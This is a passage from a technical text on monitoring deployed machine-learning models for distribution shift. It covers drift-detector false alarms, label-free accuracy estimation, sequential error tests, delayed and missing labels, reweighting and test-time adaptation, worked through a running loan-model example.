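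*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often detectors raise false alarms. Singh drew each simulated day's records at random from the same census data as the reference, so there was no drift. A PSI above 0.2 counted as an alarm. The last column of the table gives Singh's counts, averaged over five runs.

| Records per day | Average PSI from noise alone | PSI threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
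|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 1.6 |

The middle columns come from a standard approximation that *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) also uses. If nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, where n is the size of the new sample and m is the size of the reference. The mean of that distribution is the number of bins minus one, so with ten bins and a very large reference, the average PSI is about 9/n.

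At 50 records a day, noise alone brings the average PSI close to the alarm threshold of 0.2. A single feature would exceed the threshold on about 35% of days, and at least one of 14 independent features would exceed it almost every day. At 100 records a day, the same calculation predicts false alarms on only about seven days, but Singh counted 29. Rare values probably explain much of the difference, because the approximation used in the calculation fails when a bin is expected to contain only one or two records.

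Singh's results for the other detectors are less reliable. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show the same counts with and without it. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, nearly twice the correct value for 14 features. Without correction, KS should have raised false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days if the features were independent, but the tables show an average of at most 0.4 days. The software may have applied a correction in both cases.

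In the same study, MMD almost never raised a false alarm, but it failed to detect a 20-year shift in people's ages. The kernel is a likely cause, because one column of the census data is a survey weight that often exceeds 100,000. Differences in that column would outweigh a 20-year age difference unless the developer rescaled the columns, and Singh does not list rescaling among the preparation steps.

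Other studies give stronger evidence about testing features separately. Hinder and colleagues ran KS on artificial samples with different numbers of features, using 500 samples for each number. As they added features, samples without drift became harder to tell from samples with drift, because at least one feature was likely to differ by chance. In Pullu and colleagues' test on Trendyol's data, KS raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was drift. Some columns worked like identification numbers and differed because of how the researchers drew the two samples, so correcting for multiple tests would not have helped.

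Developers can set better thresholds by simulation. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe drawing many random samples of the right size from the reference distribution, calculating the statistic for each, and using the value that only 5% exceed as the threshold. Real records from a stable period work better, if available, because they include ordinary day-to-day variation that random draws leave out. For very large samples, developers can also require a minimum effect size so that trivial changes don't raise an alarm.

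Correcting for many tests does not always require much more data. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 145 applicants per sample to detect the lender's drop in agreement nine times out of ten. If the lender had 100 yes-or-no features and tested the agreement of every pair, it would run 4,950 tests. With the Bonferroni correction, it would need about 450 applicants per sample to detect the same change equally often. Detecting a much smaller change would require far more applicants.

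### Changes that inputs cannot reveal

If the lender recorded only A, the share of applicants with a "yes" would not change, so no test of the inputs could detect the model's fall in accuracy, however large the samples. Tan and colleagues make the general point that, without labels, a detector can find a change in the relation between inputs and labels only if the inputs also change.

Adding more features helps only if the change affects how they relate to one another. Suppose A's match rate with repayment had fallen from 90% to 80% while S's had risen from 80% to 90%. The two features would still agree for 74% of applicants, and all four combinations of their values would be as common as before, so the inputs would show no change even though the model had lost 10 points of accuracy.

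Conversely, the same change in inputs can be harmful or harmless. In the lender's case, agreement between A and S fell to 56% because A became a worse predictor. If A had stayed at 90% and S had fallen from 80% to 57.5%, agreement would also have fallen to 56%, with the same mix of inputs. But the model would still have been 90% accurate, because it follows A.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell such cases apart with a small number of labels. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, obtains labels for the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and checks the model's predictions against them. For the lender, these inputs would be applicants for whom A and S disagree. The model is right on only 27% of them if A has become outdated but on 87% if S has, so a few dozen labels would be enough. A person can often label photographs in an afternoon,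 but the lender would have to wait for those applicants to repay or default.

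## Estimating and tracking accuracy after deployment

A change in the inputs and a loss of accuracy can each happen without the other. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises a model's error by more than a chosen tolerance, and benign otherwise. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits, tested it on altered ones and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them was not consistently harmful, but moving them within the frame was, although people can still read the moved digits easily. Conversely, if the lender recorded only feature A (work in a growing industry), its inputs would not reveal the fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%.

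A developer can estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone, which is quick but depends on assumptions about the shift. The alternative is to collect true outcomes for some recent cases and count the errors.

### Estimates from confidence

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it chose. If the model is still well calibrated on new inputs, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy, so the developer can estimate accuracy without labels.

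The lender's model, trained on synthetic data, is 98.7% confident when A and S (repayment of an earlier loan) agree and 82.6% confident when they differ. They agree in 77% of synthetic rows and for 56% of current applicants, so its average confidence is

synthetic data: 0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 82.6% = 95.0%

current data: 0.56 × 98.7% + 0.44 × 82.6% = 91.6%

The estimate falls by 3.4 points, while true accuracy on current data is 60%. The model is slightly less confident because the features more often support different predictions, but its confidence in each case still reflects the old relation between A and repayment.

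Recalibrating the model on real source records only partly corrects the accuracy estimate. The model's confidence would then be 97.3% when the features agree and 69.2% when they differ, giving an estimated accuracy of 84.9% for current applicants. Importance weighting, which reweights labelled source records to match the current mix of inputs, gives the same figure. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(y | x) has not changed, which is not true for the lender.

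Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need the confidence values themselves to be right:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source records that it was not trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those records exceeds. If accuracy is 90%, then 90% of the records should be above the threshold.
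3. Estimate accuracy on new data as the share of new inputs above that threshold.

ATC assumes that the share of inputs with confidence above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy after deployment. The lender's model has only two levels of confidence, so no threshold has exactly 90% of source records above it. If the lender breaks ties at random, it counts every case where the features agree, and 16 in 26 of the others, as above the threshold. This gives an estimated accuracy of 83.1% for current applicants.

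Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a two-feature problem much like the lender's. One feature is misleading, and its correlation with the label changes after training. But the other separates the two classes perfectly, so the label for any given input never changes. In the lender's problem, S is right only 80% of the time, so P(y | x) can change when A becomes less reliable.

### Estimates from disagreement

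Training the same network twice, with different random seeds, produces two models that disagree on some inputs. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate at which the two models disagree on unlabelled test data is close to their error rate.

The explanation is again calibration, this time of the set of all possible training runs. Suppose that for some group of applicants, 80% of runs predict repayment and 80% of the applicants do repay. Two runs disagree about an applicant with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A single run is wrong when it predicts repayment for someone who defaults or default for someone who repays. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

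Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that this calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels. The lender's case is worse, because every run trained on enough of its synthetic data would follow A. The runs would never disagree, so the estimated accuracy would be 100%.

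| Method | Estimate for source-period data | Estimate for current data |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Average confidence, recalibrated on source records | 90% | 84.9% |
| ATC, with ties broken at random | 90% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement between two training runs | 100% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 60% |

A related method estimates accuracy from how often many different models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracies on old and new data lie close to a straight line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree often lie close to the same line, though the paper does not claim this always holds. The developer can fit the line to the agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to convert accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data. The method would systematically overestimate performance when models rely on a correlation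 that does not hold in the new data, whether the correlation is spurious, as *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns, or outdated.

Disagreement can also trigger an alarm without giving an estimate of accuracy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models. They draw many sets of predictions from that range and record the largest share of predictions in any one set that differ from the main model's. They repeat this on samples of familiar data to learn what is normal, and raise an alarm if the figure for new data is unusually high. The monitor does not need to keep the training data, which is useful when that data is private. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

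### Why labels are sometimes necessary

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating a model's accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled new inputs can work under every shift. These data determine the accuracy on the new inputs only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y | x) for those inputs. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift meets this condition, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

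In the lender example described earlier, the model is 60% accurate if A has become less reliable and 90% accurate if S has, but the current inputs could look the same in both cases. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels would then give the same estimate for both, so it would be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

### Results on real shifts

Label-free estimates have still often been accurate on benchmarks. Garg and colleagues measured the average difference, in percentage points, between each estimate and true accuracy. The table gives their results after calibration on source data.

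| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals of types missing from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects of types missing from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate throughout, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points when familiar categories contained unfamiliar types of animal or object.

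*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns such estimates into a test of whether accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen margin. A logistic regression fitted to labelled source records uses signals such as confidence to estimate the chance that each prediction is correct. The filter then compares the average estimate on old and new data, and declares the model suitable only if it can rule out a drop larger than the margin. On satellite images, it detected drops of more than 3 points with 100% accuracy.

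With a margin of 10 points and enough applicants, the same filter would wrongly classify the lender's model as suitable. Its estimate, like average confidence recalibrated on source records, would fall only from 90% to 84.9%. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about the shift, nobody can ensure that predicted chances are calibrated on new data.

More recent work has reduced the errors but still relies on the assumption. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrated each class separately, because models are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. This cut ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points across three tasks. Only one task, classifying skin lesions photographed at seven other institutions, involved real shifts; the other two used artificially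 corrupted images. Estimates of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, were much worse, and even a combination of several methods was off by 14.8 points on average.

Li and colleagues designed their method for changes in equipment or procedure, such as a new scanner, that do not change what the labels mean. They advise checking a small labelled sample if the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate accuracy under shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing methods to their reliance on the evaluated model's own outputs, and adds a second, more general model as a check. A second model would help the lender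 only if it had been trained on more recent loans.

### What 20 labels can show

A small random sample of true outcomes can detect a large loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender checks 20 recent predictions and raises an alarm if at least six are wrong. If the error rate is still 10%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If the error rate has risen to 40%, the chance of an alarm is about 87%. This test makes no assumption about the type of shift, but the sample must be random.

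A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 8 errors, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 20% to 60%. The sample is also too small to reliably detect a modest loss of accuracy. If the error rate had risen from 10% to 15%, the chance of an alarm would be only about 7%.

The false-alarm rate applies to one check. If the lender draws a new sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is

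1 − 0.989^12 ≈ 13%

over a year and about 49% over five years. Requiring seven errors would lower the one-year figure to about 3%, but each check would then detect a 40% error rate only 75% of the time. Two monthly checks together would detect it about 94% of the time, so the stricter rule mostly costs the lender a delay.

### Detectors that follow the error rate

If outcomes arrive one at a time, a detector can update the error rate after each one. João Gama and colleagues published an early and widely used example, the drift detection method (DDM), in 2004:

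1. After n outcomes, calculate the error rate p and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. Store the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. Issue a warning if p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and start storing new examples.
4. Declare drift if p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. The developer can then retrain on the stored examples.

The error rate in DDM covers every outcome since the detector started, so a long period of good performance dilutes a recent change. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, discards old outcomes once they no longer match recent ones:

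1. Add each new outcome to a window.
2. Consider the ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁.
3. If the error rates of the two parts differ by at least √[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)], where n = n₀ + n₁, report a change and drop the oldest outcomes.
4. Repeat until no split shows such a difference.

The setting δ limits the chance of a false report at each step. The table shows how many new outcomes each detector would need before it reported a rise in the lender's error rate from 10% to 40%, assuming δ is 0.05 and errors arrive at exactly those rates.

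| Outcomes before the change | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 203 | 77 |

With ten times as much history, DDM takes about three times as long, while ADWIN is hardly slower.

Neither detector limits the overall chance of a false alarm. ADWIN limits the chance only at each step, so the risk builds up over thousands of steps.

### Sequential tests

Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated data to show that repeated checks can raise the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary statistical bound with a 10% error rate worked as intended when they checked it once. When they checked it repeatedly as the sample grew towards 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

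Their solution uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however often anyone checks them:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 points, and the largest acceptable chance δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the model's error in the source period from labelled records. With 1,000 records in one of their simulations, it was about 2.5 points above the measured error.
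3. After each new label, update a lower bound on the model's error in use.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the error never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ. The guarantee also covers gradual drift, but the test then tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a recent rise takes longer to show.

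*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes this kind of test as a series of bets, which makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose the lender starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that its error rate is above 10%. Each wrong prediction multiplies the money by 4, and each correct one multiplies it by 2/3. If the error rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

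so the money does not grow on average. A standard theorem, Ville's inequality, then limits the chance that it ever reaches £20 to 1 in 20. The lender can check the total after every label and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever doing so falsely. If the error rate is 40% from the start, the alarm takes about 12 labels on average.

A change that comes later is harder to detect. After 100 labels with 10% errors, almost all of the money is gone, and if the error rate then rose to 40%, it would take more than 80 further labels to reach £20. The lender could start a new bet with every label, but each bet adds to the chance of a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, every detector has to require stronger evidence over time, and its worst-case delay grows at least with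 the logarithm of the time already elapsed.

Many monitoring systems can tolerate an occasional false alarm. They can instead set a minimum for the average time before one occurs, and the worst-case delay in detecting a change then does not depend on when the change happens. For example, the lender could start a new £1 bet with every label and raise an alarm when any bet reaches £1,000. The average time to a false alarm would then be at least 1,000 labels, and the lender would detect a rise to 40% within about 25 labels on average.

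*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller rises in error take longer to detect on average. If the lender's error rate rose only to 20%, even a bet designed for that rate would need roughly 160 labels to detect the change.

### Combining labels with unlabelled cases

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make each label go further by using a second model to predict the missing ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

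error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by predicted labels + average of (true error − error judged by predicted labels) on labelled cases

The last term corrects for the second model's errors. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds without assumptions about that model.

Suppose the lender's second model follows S. It disagrees with the main model about 44% of current applicants, so the error estimated from predicted labels is 44%. Among labelled applicants, the true error is on average 4 points lower than this kind of estimate, and subtracting the difference gives the correct 40%. With plenty of unlabelled applicants, the lender needs about 17% fewer labels for the same precision. Weighting the predicted labels optimally would increase this reduction to about 35%, and Zhang and colleagues' method learns the weight from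 past data.

They tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. The table shows roughly when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Error passed the limit | Labels and predicted labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Questions to a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

On the images, a monitor with no true labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the test. On the language task, using a better second model to supply labels brought the average alarm forward from step 509 with a small model to step 450 with GPT-4.1. The savings are useful but modest, and all of these shifts were artificial.

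### Late outcomes

Some outcomes aren't known for years. If the lender needs 25 labels to detect a change and each label takes a year to arrive, detecting it will take at least a year, however many applicants the lender has.

The first outcomes to arrive can also be misleading. A borrower can default on a three-year loan within months, but full repayment usually takes three years. If the lender counted only loans with known outcomes after six months, nearly all would be defaults, and the model would look far too optimistic even if nothing had changed. A fairer check compares loans at the same age. For example, the lender can compare the share of borrowers who missed a payment in their first six months this year with the same share in the source period. Missed payments are only a substitute for default, so the lender should also check whether they still predict it.

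### Missing and altered outcomes

A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Suppose the lender approves only applicants with a "yes" for A, and 90% of them still repay. Among the other half of applicants, the share who would repay has risen from 10% to 70%. The model's accuracy has therefore fallen from 90% to 30% among refused applicants, and to 60% overall. The lender can't detect this drop from its repayment records because they cover only approved applicants, for whom accuracy is still 90%.

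The remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. If it refuses 1,000 people a month, approving 2% of them would provide 20 outcomes. At a 70% error rate, at least six of those predictions would almost certainly be wrong. The lender must then weight the results by the size of each group:

overall error = share approved × error among approved + share refused × error in the sample

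Without the weights, the 20 sampled borrowers would barely affect the average, because ordinary approvals far outnumber them. The lender will lose money when some of these borrowers default, but without the sample it has no evidence about half of its decisions.

In other settings, acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 patients die instead of 40, so the model appears to have overestimated the danger. Pouget and colleagues point out that the outcome without treatment cannot be observed. The hospital should at least record which patients received the treatment, so that it does not mistake the treatment's success for drift. If ethical, it could also hide the predictions for a random group of patients to provide a direct comparison.

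### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, but a targeted sample can detect some changes more reliably. The lender can again target the cases where A and S disagree, since the model's error rate on them has risen from 31% to 73%. If the lender labels 20 of these cases and raises an alarm at 12 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.6% and the chance of detecting the change is about 93%. Both figures are better than those for a random sample of 20.

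*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) automates this choice. Its method estimates performance without labels as the data gradually changes, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the method requests labels for the cases that contribute most to it.

Targeting uncertain cases can miss errors the model makes with confidence. If A and S had both become outdated, the model would also make more mistakes when they agree, where it is 98.7% confident. Some labels should therefore go to randomly chosen cases.

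### Heart surgery in the UK

*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows how gradually a model's performance can decline in practice. The researchers used records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery at 42 UK hospitals, 2.76% of whom died in hospital. They trained models to predict these deaths using real, not synthetic, records of operations from 2012 to 2016, then tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019.

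The table gives the straight-line trend in AUC for four of the models. The final column follows from the other two.

| Model | AUC at the start of 2017 | Change per month | AUC in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.839 | −0.0004 | 0.829 |
| XGBoost | 0.843 | −0.0007 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | −0.0009 | 0.807 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | −0.0014 | 0.795 |

Over just more than two years, the neural network lost about 11% of its advantage over random guessing, and the random forest lost about 3%. XGBoost began with the highest AUC but ended with a lower one than the random forest. Calibration changed much less. The neural network's calibration error grew by about 0.14 percentage points.

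Dong and colleagues based their main ranking on a composite of five measures, including AUC and calibration. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”* (2024), a reviewer objects that the measures capture different things and are hard to interpret when combined. Dong and colleagues reply that a single score helps to rank models when the measures conflict. The separate measures are more useful for monitoring, because a fall in AUC and a loss of calibration need different repairs.

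The evidence is probably weaker than the study's significance tests suggest, because several compare 1,000 random resamples of the same patients, which adds no new information. In one such test, a difference of 0.0009 between XGBoost and the random forest on the composite score was highly significant, but a standard test of their AUCs showed no significant difference.

Some of the sharpest drops in performance, in late 2017 and the summer of 2018, coincided with changes in the mix of urgent and planned operations, which suggests but doesn't prove that those changes caused the drops. The study also didn't train new models on the later patients, so performance may have declined partly because those patients' outcomes were harder for any model to predict.

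In-hospital deaths become known much sooner than loan defaults, but they are rare. At the study's average death rate, about 70 of the roughly 2,600 patients in a typical month died. The standard error of an AUC based on so few deaths is about 0.03, almost as large as the neural network's total decline. One month of data, even from the whole country, was therefore too little to detect the decline, and a single hospital would have needed far longer.

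## Correcting for shift without new labels

While a lender waits for enough repayments to train a new model, it can try to correct the old one using only unlabelled inputs. Each correction relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same. If the assumption is wrong, the correction may not help or may make the model worse.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, where P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Each training example gets the weight

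w(x) = U(x) / Q(x)

which is the probability of its inputs in use divided by their probability in the training data. If pensioners make up 1% of a clinic's training records and 50% of its current patients, each pensioner in the training data counts 50 times. As with the density ratio described earlier, the weighted average loss on the training data then equals the expected loss in use. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, credit the idea to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000.

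A classifier can estimate the weights:

1. Combine equal numbers of training inputs and current inputs.
2. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that an input is current.
3. Set w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

Lipton and colleagues caution that there is no theoretical guarantee that weights estimated in this way are correct.

Large weights also make training less stable, because a few examples dominate. The effective sample size is a rough measure of how much data remains:

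effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 10,000 training records, the clinic's effective sample size is about 400. A developer can cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. Sometimes it is better to train without weights.

Weighting helps most when a model is too simple to fit every kind of input. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation fits best where the weighted examples are most common. A flexible model with plenty of data may already be accurate for every age group, and weighting then mostly adds noise.

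Weighting cannot create inputs that the generator never produced. If the synthetic data contains no self-employed applicants, there are no such rows to weight. Generated images may have the same problem, because a classifier that detects them as well as Odunlami and colleagues' network does would give nearly all of them a weight close to zero.

For the lender, features A (work in a growing industry) and S (repayment of an earlier loan) disagree in 23% of synthetic rows and for 44% of current applicants. Rows where they disagree get a weight of 1.91, and the others get 0.73. The 1,000 weighted rows still have an effective size of about 800, but, as with covariance matching, the model still follows A and is still 60% accurate.

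Useful weights would also have to depend on the label. They would be 120/190, or 0.63, for rows where only A matches the label, and 320/40, or 8, for rows where only S does. The lender can't calculate these without current labels.

### Label-shift correction

Under label shift, the inputs within each class do not change, so a classifier's error rates within each class stay the same. Those rates and the share of cases it flags together show how common each class has become.

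Take a test for a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. If π is the share of patients who are ill, then

share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

π = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 20% of current patients are ill, and both rates are 90% on real patients. The classifier flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% of patients. A developer who measured the rates on synthetic patients might believe that both were 95%. The two estimates of π are

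with rates from real data: (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%

with rates from synthetic data: (0.26 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 23.3%

Collecting more unlabelled patients does not remove this error. The error is proportionally larger for rare diseases. If only 1% of patients were ill, the classifier would flag 10.8%, and correcting with the rates measured on synthetic data would give an estimate of 6.4%. The developer should therefore measure the rates on labelled real records that the model was not trained on. Records from the source period are recent enough if the label-shift assumption holds.

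Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source records that belong to class j and that the model assigns to class i. Let m be the list of shares of current cases that the model assigns to each class. The ratio of each class's current share to its source share is then given by

w = C⁻¹ m

The method needs three conditions:

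- The inputs within each class have not changed.
- Every class that occurs in use also occurs in the source data.
- The matrix C is invertible, which with two classes means that sensitivity and specificity do not add up to exactly 1.

The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a weak one makes the estimate noisier. In the disease example, dividing by 0.80 multiplies random error in the flagged share by 1.25. If both rates were 60%, the divisor would be 0.20 and the error would be multiplied by five. Noise can make an estimate negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero.

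They then retrain the model, weighting each example by the ratio for its class. A quicker option is to multiply the model's probability for each class by that ratio and rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier flu example, the ratios of winter to summer shares are 0.30/0.05 for flu and 0.70/0.95 for no flu. Applying them changes a feverish patient's probability of flu from 30% to the correct 77%. If the training data was synthetic and had a different mix of classes, the denominators must be the class shares in the synthetic data.

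Lipton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs with artificial label shifts. If the future mix of classes is unknown, they recommend making all classes equally common in the training data, which is easy to do with a generator. They also warn that correcting when no shift has occurred can damage a model, so a developer should test for a shift first.

A developer can partly check the label-shift assumption without labels by weighting the source records by the estimated ratios and comparing their inputs with current inputs. The lender's model predicts repayment for half of applicants in both periods, so the method estimates that the repayment rate is unchanged and leaves the model as it is, at 60% accuracy. But A and S agree in 74% of source records and for only 56% of current applicants, so the check would show that something other than the repayment rate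 had changed.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a neural network on unlabelled inputs while it is in use. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a widely used method for networks with batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale each internal signal z:

output = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, which an ordinary network keeps from training, and γ and β are learned settings. For each new batch of inputs, Tent does the following:

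1. It replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation for the new batch.
2. It makes predictions and calculates their average entropy, −(sum of p log p) over the classes, which is low when the model is confident.
3. It adjusts γ and β slightly to reduce the entropy. The adjustment affects the next batch.

The first step helps when a new camera or bad weather shifts the network's internal signals without changing what the images show. The second and third rely on confident predictions usually being more accurate.

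On small photographs with severe artificial corruption, such as noise or blur, updating μ and σ reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the full Tent method reduced it to 14.3%. But on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested adaptation methods on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Tent improved accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and new normalisation statistics alone improved it by 12.2. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate.

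Artificial corruption leaves the correct labels unchanged, but natural shifts may change them. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on models moved between three collections of faces that differed in their sources, demographics and labelling. The methods included T3A, which updates a typical example of each class, and SHOT, which retrains the network's earlier layers on labels the network itself predicted.

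| Training data | Data in use | No adaptation | Tent | T3A | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | RAF-DB | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% | 69.7% |
| FERPlus | RAF-DB | 81.0% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 67.1% |
| AffectNet | FERPlus | 58.8% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| FERPlus | AffectNet | 41.8% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 53.2% |

SHOT gave the largest gain in the study, 11 points, but lost 23 points when there was no shift. Turnbull and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on the similarity of the datasets and the quality of the new labels, but a developer without labels can measure only the similarity.

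### Realistic streams of inputs

Most tests shuffle the images, but a camera may show the same object for many frames. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this similarity between neighbouring inputs from gradual changes in the environment. *ADVMEM* (2025) built a benchmark from objects tracked through video and found that existing methods had limitations on such streams.

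When one class dominates a stream, a model that learns from its own predictions can come to predict that class too often. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) studied how this leads to collapse, in which the model predicts only a few classes. The paper tested EATA, a version of Tent that skips unreliable and repetitive inputs, on streams in which a small, changing set of classes dominated. EATA was stable at a low learning rate but collapsed in four of eight runs at a rate 60 times as high. Tent collapsed in all three runs even on a balanced stream, though only at learning rates at least 320 times its best setting.

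They also propose a warning sign that needs no labels, the effective number of classes:

exp(−sum of p log p), where p is each class's average predicted probability over recent inputs

The number is 1,000 if the model uses 1,000 classes equally and 50 if it uses only 50 equally. In the experiments, errors tended to rise as this number fell. The remedy adjusts recent predictions so that all classes are about equally common, then trains the model partly on the adjusted predictions. This prevented collapse in all eight EATA runs and reduced the average error from 77% to 57%. However, when only 50 classes were present and adaptation was already stable, the remedy raised the final error from 44.2% to 48.7%.

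Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured accuracy on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs under several time limits. In the middle column below, an image counts as wrong if the system was too busy to process it.

| Method | No time limit | Images arrive as fast as an unadapted model can process them | Adaptation stops after one second of extra computing |
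|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% |

Tent took about 2.4 times as long per batch as the unadapted model, so it missed most of the images in the middle test. In the last test, its accuracy fell to 0.1% once adaptation stopped, because the network then relied on normalisation statistics from only about 18 batches. A developer who might pause adaptation should save a working copy of the model first.

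### How adaptation can reinforce an outdated correlation

Reducing entropy makes a model more confident in the answers it already gives. If those answers rely on an outdated correlation, adaptation can make the model rely on it more.

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression that codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and calculates

score = a × A + s × S

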